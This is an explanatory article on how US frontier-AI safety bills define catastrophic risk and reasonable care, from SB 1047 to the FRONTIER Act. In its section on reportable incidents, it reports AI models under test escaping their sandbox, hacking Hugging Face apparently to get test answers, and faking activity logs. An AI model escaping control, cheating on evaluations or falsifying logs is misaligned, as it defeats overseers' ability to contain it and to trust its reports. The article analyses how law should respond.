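# Unreasonable risk, cost-benefit tests and conflicting standards in AI safety law

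## How "unreasonable risk" entered AI safety law

"Unreasonable risk" is a legal phrase for a danger that one party may not impose on others. It has long been used in accident and product safety law. Since 2024 legislators have tried to apply it, or similar standards, to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models above a size threshold set in the law, usually 10^26 computing operations in training. These bills aim to prevent very large harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help. The best-known early bill, California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but the governor vetoed it. Most later bills and laws instead require developers to publish how they manage such dangers or, in bills that Congress has yet to pass, to satisfy an outside evaluator that they manage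 them well enough.

### Rules, legal standards and technical standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. Legislators decide in advance what counts as a breach, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to apply it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a legal standard. A judge, jury or agency has to decide, usually after the event, whether 50 miles per hour was reasonable on a foggy road. Rules are easy to apply and plan around, but they work badly in cases the drafters did not foresee. Legal standards fit more cases, but the people who must obey them are less certain what they require.

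AI laws use both rules and standards. The 10^26 threshold is a rule, so a model slightly below it is not covered, however dangerous it is. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident is also a rule. "Unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care" are standards.

Engineers use "standard" differently, to mean a technical standard, which is a document that sets out how to do something, such as test a product or organise a company's risk management. Organisations that write them include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Technical standards, government guidance and industry codes together make up recommended practice, which is not binding unless a law makes it so.

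The AI bills connect the two senses of "standard". An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's technology department. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the division's tasks included issuing "guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. These technical documents would have helped define the legal standard.

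### Negligence, expected loss and the value of a statistical life

Reasonable care is the central idea of negligence, the branch of private law that makes people who carelessly injure others pay for the damage. An injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and thereby caused the harm. Courts normally make this judgment after an injury, but SB 1047 would have required a similar one before a developer could release a model.

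Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year. A one-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person has the same expected loss, although many people would regard the two dangers differently.

US agencies compare deaths with the cost of a safeguard by using the value of a statistical life, a sum that puts a price on a small reduction in the risk of death across many people. They infer it from behaviour, such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Each agency has its own figure, and the Department of Transportation's is $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $137 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure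 is not the price of any particular person's life. At this value, the 0.01 deaths a year in the example come to $137,000 a year. Finding a credible probability for an accident that has never happened is much harder than doing this multiplication.

### From SB 1047 to the SAFE AI Act outline

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. According to a later California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a means of shutting it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. *SB 1047* would also have banned developers from making a model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban extended to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

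Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for.

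Newsom also commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then carried a much lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as an answer to a dilemma about evidence, in which legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. It concludes that a law that produces information about the risks is a sensible first step. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it gives less guidance on what to do once the disclosures show a serious danger.

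New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Congress was then debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out the following month by 99 votes to 1. As passed, the RAISE Act contained a release ban much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and in March 2026 an amending law, S8828, took the ban out and brought the rest close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's alert to its clients, lists the other changes:

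- The heavier duties now fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same line as in California.
- The maximum penalties fell by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for a repeat.
- Enforcement begins in January 2027.

The RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers in New York must also register with a new state office and, every three months, send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

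Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. California and New York ask them only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, classes the Illinois requirement as a hard obligation and reports that both other states considered mandatory third-party evaluation but dropped it. California added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text two months later. Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) have bills similar to Illinois's at earlier stages. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

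In CSIS's reading, the most demanding bills failed, and the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The main exception to this light American approach is the European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, which by CSIS's comparison covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law.

Attitudes in Washington shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered reviewing such models before release but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. In the same weeks Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft adopted most of the disclosure duties in state laws, but would have suspended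 for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

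Obernolte, Trahan and others turned the frontier-model part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, dated 23 July 2026. The duties increase with the size of the developer. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only a "very large" developer, one with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years, needs an IVO. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days provisionally or 90 days under a final order. Renewal would require a new finding.

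In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a different idea, a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government would gain some power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This was the federal proposal closest to the language of SB 1047, but the negotiators published no text. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to interviews with their two leaders, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar (Everett and Gold,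 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on 19 November 2026. They are still taking comments on the forthcoming text. The Act would combine safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties with an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections.

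### Bans, disclosure laws and verification bills

These texts fall into three groups according to what a court or regulator would have to decide. Under a release ban, it would decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Under a disclosure law, it would decide whether the developer published what the law required, told the truth, and followed its own framework. Under a verification bill, an outside body would judge whether the developer's measures are good enough.

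| Text | Group | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (August 2024) | Release ban | Dead since the veto of September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Release ban, with disclosure duties | Ban removed in March 2026 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Disclosure | Enforcement from January 2027 |
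| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Disclosure, with independent audits | Effective January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Verification | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Verification | Bill in the House |
| Senate duty of care (September 2026) | Closest to a release ban | No published text; talks stalled |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Probably verification | Outline only |

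SB 53 and the RAISE Act are slightly more than disclosure laws, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and faces penalties if it does not. But the developer chooses the risk thresholds in that framework. A developer that sets lenient thresholds, describes them honestly and keeps to them has a good case that it obeyed the law.

The FRONTIER Act provides separately for checking compliance and judging adequacy. Every large developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need an IVO to decide whether the framework and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 bring it somewhat closer to this model, but SB 315 has no licensing system for the auditors.

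The current laws require only disclosure. SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. No state now has a release ban, and no verification bill has passed. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. If it did become law, its preemption clause would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause would not affect laws of general application, such as negligence, under which people injured by an AI model can already sue its developer for taking too little care.

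## Which harms count as critical or catastrophic

The frontier-model laws leave most accidents to negligence and other general law and deal only with very large disasters. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act called such a disaster a "critical harm". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the term "catastrophic risk" for the chance of such a disaster. For example, a nerve-agent attack that kills 300 people is a critical harm, and a model that could help someone carry it out poses a catastrophic risk.

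Each definition sets a minimum size for the harm, lists the ways it can come about, and requires a causal link to the model. The table compares the wording of four texts: SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024); *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) and *California SB 53* (2025), both from copies in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws; and the FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

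| Element | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | As SB 53 |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage | At least $1 billion in damages to money or property rights | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | As SB 53, but lost share value does not count |
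| Weapons | CBRN weapon | CBRN weapon | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | By a model with no meaningful human oversight | As SB 53 |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | As SB 1047 | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | As SB 53 |
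| Escape from control | Not on the list | Not on the list | On the list | On the list |
| Catch-all | Harms of "comparable severity" | None | None | None |
| Single-incident limit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal words | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

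California's current definition has become the usual one in state law. The amended RAISE Act has the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical", although the Illinois list of crimes also includes fraud.

### Deaths, injuries and dollars

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The later texts use numbers, which are easier to apply but produce odd results near the threshold. SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an attack that kills 50 people and seriously injures no one else falls below the threshold, while one that kills 49 and seriously injures two others meets it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the figure as 50 or more, rather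 than more than 50. It also lists the size of the harm alongside the routes to it as though any one of them were enough, but under the statute a harm must both reach the required size and arise by one of those routes.

A model that helped cause 49 deaths could still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the definition concerns what a model could do. If a model helped someone poison 49 people, that would be strong evidence that it could help someone poison 60, and the developer would have to deal with that possibility. The threshold matters more when the possible harm is limited. An agent that could at worst crash one 40-seat aircraft would probably never pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

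Because the thresholds depend only on the size of the harm, they can cover a risk with a lower expected loss and exclude one with a higher expected loss. For example, SB 53 does not cover a one-in-ten chance of 40 deaths (an expected loss of four deaths), but it covers a one-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths (an expected loss of 0.06 deaths) if a court or regulator considers that risk material.

The death and property thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths comes to $685 million, somewhat below its $1 billion threshold for property damage. The RAISE Act as passed had the same property threshold, but its threshold of 100 deaths comes to $1.37 billion. The $1 billion threshold is equivalent to about 73 deaths, and SB 1047's $500 million threshold was equivalent to about 36.

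The casualty and property thresholds don't match in dollar terms when the casualties are injuries, because agencies value a serious injury well below a death but the thresholds count them equally. If a serious injury counted for a tenth of a death, 51 serious injuries would come to about $70 million. An accident that caused them would qualify as catastrophic under SB 53, but one that destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody would not.

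Inflation will also lower SB 53's property threshold in real terms, because the dollar figure is fixed. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures every year. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions annually, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of lost share value closes a gap in California's SB 53, which counts intangible property and makes no exception for shares. If a hack took 2 per cent off the market value of a $100 billion company, shareholders would lose $2 billion on paper, and a lawyer could argue that the incident passed SB 53's threshold even if repairs cost $5 million. Share prices often fall on fear and recover within weeks, so they are a poor measure of damage. The federal bill would still count other intangible property, such as trade secrets.

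### The single-incident limit

Suppose AI agents running on a frontier model carry out 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each. The victims lose $2 billion in total, twice the threshold in SB 53, but each fraud is far below it. Whether SB 53 applies depends on the meaning of "single incident", which the law does not define. A prosecutor could argue that the losses form one incident because one flaw in one model caused them all. The developer could reply that the frauds had different victims and happened on different days. The developer's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, unless the agents were working together in one campaign.

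SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed had no such limit. Both would probably have covered the frauds if the agents acted with little or no human involvement. If 1,000 human criminals had each directed the model, the frauds would have fallen outside the crime routes in all four texts.

Without the single-incident limit, a law about catastrophes could turn into a general law about crime and accidents. A model with hundreds of millions of users may play some part in more than 50 serious injuries a year through unrelated events, just as cars and telephones do. The drawback is that the limit may exclude moderate harms done separately to many people, which automation makes easier. Future of Privacy Forum observed that one federal proposal, the Great American AI Act draft, omitted the words "single incident", and another, the FRONTIER Act, put them back.

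### Listed routes and the catch-all

The listed routes to harm exclude some harms that are easily large enough to qualify. For example, if a hacker uses a model to plan an attack on a chain of hospitals and directs every step, the attack is not a relevant cyberattack under SB 53, because a human oversees it. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model gave "precise instructions" and the hospitals counted as critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would cover some such cases by adding cyber weapons to the weapons that a model must not help people develop.

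The lists can also leave out accidents. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to calculate drug doses, doctors approve the results, and an error kills 200 patients in a weekend. This would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because nobody built a weapon, the model did not escape anyone's control, and it did not act without human oversight. It might have counted under SB 1047, which had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

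A catch-all clause protects the public against routes to harm that legislators failed to imagine, a real concern with a technology that changes every few months. But it would have left developers guessing, before release, which other harms a court might later consider comparable. That uncertainty was a serious problem in a release ban such as SB 1047. It would matter less in a disclosure law, because a developer that was unsure could describe one more risk.

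### How much the model must contribute

None of the four texts defines "materially enable" or "materially contribute". "Materially" rules out trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in bomb-making instructions. In ordinary usage, to enable a harm is to make it possible, while to contribute to it is only to play a part. SB 53's wording therefore seems to require a weaker link to the harm than SB 1047's, though a court could read the two phrases the same way.

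The RAISE Act as passed was more specific about harm inflicted by a human who used the model. It held the developer responsible only under three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

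The "probable consequence" requirement is hard to meet, because hardly any developer would expect its model to lead to a chemical attack, even if the chance were high enough to worry about.

Suppose a team of trained chemists has a 5 per cent chance of making a nerve agent on its own and a 6 per cent chance with a model's help. If the team succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is only about one in six, so a court that asked whether the attack would probably have failed without the model would answer no. But if a successful attack would kill 5,000 people, the extra percentage point adds 50 expected deaths per attempt.

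So the model's help is a small share of the cause but a large addition to expected loss, and the statutes leave open which measure makes a contribution material. Expected loss suits a law meant to prevent harm, but used alone it would also make search engines and laboratory software material contributors, because they too raise a skilled attacker's chances a little. SB 53's weapons route also requires "expert-level assistance", which concerns the quality of the help rather than how much the recipient needed it. The FRONTIER Act drops those words and requires only that the help is not publicly available, so more would depend on the meaning of "materially contribute" under that bill.

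### Public information

A developer should not be responsible for a disaster merely because its model repeated a chemistry textbook. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. SB 53 excludes information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. The difference matters when a model combines scattered facts. Suppose five published papers each describe one step in making a toxin, and a model turns them into a working recipe. A developer could have argued under SB 1047 that all the information was already public. That argument is weaker under SB 53, because nobody had published anything similar to the finished recipe.

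SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on what counts as another source. SB 1047 disqualified only models large enough for the bill to cover, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller model that gave the same answer. SB 53 disqualifies all foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size, so developers can't excuse their models' output by pointing to each other's models that give the same dangerous information. The RAISE Act as passed had no exclusion for information available elsewhere, so a developer would have had to argue that providing freely available information did not materially enable the harm.

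The exclusions apply only to information. An agent that breaks into a power company with well-known hacking tools gets no exemption, since the harm comes from what the agent did.

### Foreseeable and material risks

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only a "foreseeable and material" risk, but do not define either word. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. If courts apply this meaning, a developer could not make a danger unforeseeable by declining to test for it. But a capability that surprised the whole field might still fall outside the definition. "Material" most naturally means significant enough to affect a decision. It excludes remote possibilities but does not set a minimum probability.

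These words partly serve the purpose that "unreasonable risk" served in the earlier texts. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed defined the harm without reference to its probability. Probability mattered only when a court applied the release ban. SB 53 makes probability part of the definition, but a risk that meets the definition does not by itself bar release.

### Reportable incidents and the OpenAI escape

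The laws also require developers to report certain events that fall short of a catastrophe, and their definitions of these events differ more than their definitions of catastrophe. An incident in July 2026 shows the effect. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that about 700 agents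 joined the attack and some faked parts of their own activity logs.

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited. Nobody died, and there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. The attack involved two of the routes to catastrophic harm listed in SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control, but did too little harm to meet the law's threshold.

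Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on a separate definition, "critical safety incident". Under SB 53 this includes:

- loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), if either causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

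On 10 August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". No one was injured, so this is clearly right for loss of control, but it is less clear for deception, which does not require injury. The statutory exclusion applies to an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion is too narrow to cover it, contrary to what KQED reported. METR and its partner Redwood Research published their report in late August, after the hearing. If agents faked their logs to avoid monitoring, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident, although the state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

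The other three texts would have made reporting more likely. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control is a critical safety incident even if it hurts nobody, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. SB 1047 covered autonomous behaviour and failures of technical controls that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the escape, but OpenAI could have replied that the escape revealed a risk without increasing it. The RAISE Act as passed avoided that argument because it required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

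A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by saying that its drafters did not intend to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair concern about routine breaches, but a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company is close to the centre of what the law is about. Such an event is a warning of larger ones, and the warning is most useful to regulators before anyone has died. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, asked California in August to strengthen it. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

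### Whether the thresholds make smaller disasters acceptable

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The article objected that, under these thresholds, causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem".

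The usual reply is that a threshold decides which law applies, and other laws deal with the smaller harms. A state may require a special licence for lorries above a certain weight without permitting anyone to drive a lighter one dangerously. Under the RAISE Act as passed, duties were explicitly "cumulative" with those under other law and did not limit anyone's existing rights. In response to the OpenAI escape, for example, California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The suit does not depend on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, and asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices.

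The reply works well for compensation and punishment, but less well for prevention. According to TechSpot, the Anthropic draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to stop a release, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. If officials learned that a model was likely to cause 40 deaths, the draft would give them no power to block it. A state or an injured person could still go to court under general law, but the California suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the escape. The thresholds do not make smaller disasters lawful, but the government would have to rely on slower and less specialised tools to prevent them.

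## Reasonable care and unreasonable risk in AI bills

The definition of critical harm determines which disasters a law covers, but not how hard a developer must work to prevent them or how much risk may remain when a model goes on sale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used a standard of reasonableness for both. It required a developer "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

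### Care, risk and the release ban

"Reasonable care" describes the developer's conduct, such as the tests it runs, the safeguards it installs and how it responds to worrying results. "Unreasonable risk" describes the danger the model still poses with its safeguards working. A developer that does everything a careful company would do meets the duty of reasonable care, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. Since only unreasonable risks count, it does not have to eliminate every conceivable risk of disaster.

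In most negligence cases, "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" set the same standard, because taking reasonable care means not exposing other people to unreasonable risk. They set different standards in SB 1047 because the bill contained both a duty of care and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the ban did not mention care. Suppose a company runs every test that experts recommend, and the last one shows that a biology student could use the model to make a dangerous pathogen, a problem nobody knows how to fix. The company has taken reasonable care so far, but the ban would stop it from releasing the model. A company that ran no tests and happened to build a harmless model would have violated the duty of care but not the ban.

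SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk is harder to apply to dangers that nobody detects before release. Suppose a company takes reasonable care in testing its model, finds nothing and releases it, and six months later users discover that it can design nerve agents. SB 1047 did not specify whether a court should assess the risk with the knowledge available at release or with hindsight, so it is unclear whether the company would have broken the ban. Judging with hindsight would have made the ban close to strict liability, or liability without fault. The more natural reading is that a court should use what the developer knew or could have found out, since a risk is a probability and probabilities depend on evidence. But a cautious lawyer could not have ruled out the hindsight reading.

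SB 1047 gave courts more help with care than with risk. It listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks

No such list applied to "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation of the bill, defined it circularly as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

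### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Earlier versions of SB 1047 required more of developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the text as the committee proposed to amend it in June 2024. That text required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

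Reasonable assurance concerns confidence in the result, while reasonable care concerns effort. The difference matters most when the science is poor. Suppose the best available tests cannot show whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon. A developer that has run those tests properly has taken reasonable care, but it cannot give reasonable assurance because the results do not justify confidence either way.

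The bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents nevertheless claimed that a developer would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of its model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". That claim misread the text. In a civil suit, the attorney general would normally have had to prove the violation.

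The complaint was fairer about the bill's "limited duty exemption", which was for developers that could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer could not test a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption.

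The same amendments made the release ban stricter. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee noticed that "refrain" can mean merely to hold oneself back from an impulse, so a developer might argue that it only had to try, and it substituted a flat prohibition. It also deleted a similar instruction about training, so developers could still train a potentially dangerous model as long as they took reasonable measures to control the risk.

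In August 2024, Wiener replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard in SB 1047 with "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways, developers cannot foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. Brookings judged that the change would probably make safety less rigorous but the law more certain, because courts have hundreds of years of decisions on reasonable care and far fewer on reasonable assurance.

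That seems right about the duty, but the ban did not depend on assurance or care, and the change of wording left it in place. A developer with inconclusive tests would have met its duty of care and still had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A less noticed change in the final bill did soften the ban. The June text applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". A dangerous capability that nobody was likely to use might have triggered the June version, but the likelihood of use clearly mattered under the final one.

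### The Hand formula

The best-known account of what reasonable care requires comes from a case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, and he put the question as algebra. If B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, then a person who omits the precaution is negligent when

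B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

A model might have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, a loss equivalent to about 1,460 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The expected loss is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, reasonable care requires it because it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

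This version of the formula is a marginal test of whether one more safeguard would prevent more expected loss than it costs. If the expected loss is $20 million, a safeguard that halves the chance of harm prevents $10 million of it. At a price of $15 million, that safeguard would cost less than the whole expected loss but more than it saved.

Under the marginal test, a developer may stop adding safeguards when the next one would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose that, with the $5 million safeguard in place, a second would cost $6 million and halve the chance of harm again. Reasonable care does not require the second safeguard, because it would reduce the expected loss by only $5 million. The developer has then taken reasonable care, but an expected loss of $10 million a year remains. The developer could still avoid that risk by not releasing the model. To judge that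 option, a court would have to compare the model's total benefits with its total risks.

B includes costs to people other than the developer. If the $5 million safeguard is a filter that refuses questions about viruses, it will also block some vaccine researchers. If their lost work is worth $7 million a year, the full cost is $12 million and the filter is no longer worth having. A developer might give approved laboratories unfiltered access, which would lower the cost, and the duty could then require the filter again.

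P, the yearly probability of disaster, is the least reliable number in the formula. In this example the safeguard breaks even when P is one in 2,000. At one in 1,000 the expected savings are twice the cost, and at one in 10,000 they are only a fifth of it. Competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened. The formula makes it clear that they disagree about P, but a judge would still have to choose between their estimates.

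Courts seldom calculate the Hand formula. Under California's standard instruction, juries consider what a reasonably careful person would do in the same situation, without a formula. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the same factors as Hand did: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions. SB 1047 did not direct courts to use the formula, but they would probably have weighed these factors anyway, because the legislature borrowed a standard phrase and courts usually give such phrases their established meaning.

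### The risk-utility test for product design

Lawyers use a related test, called the risk-utility test, in claims that a product's design was defective. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction vehicle that injured its operator, the California Supreme Court told juries to weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The test resembles the Hand formula, but it applies to the product rather than the maker's behaviour, so a manufacturer cannot defend a bad design by showing that its engineers worked hard.

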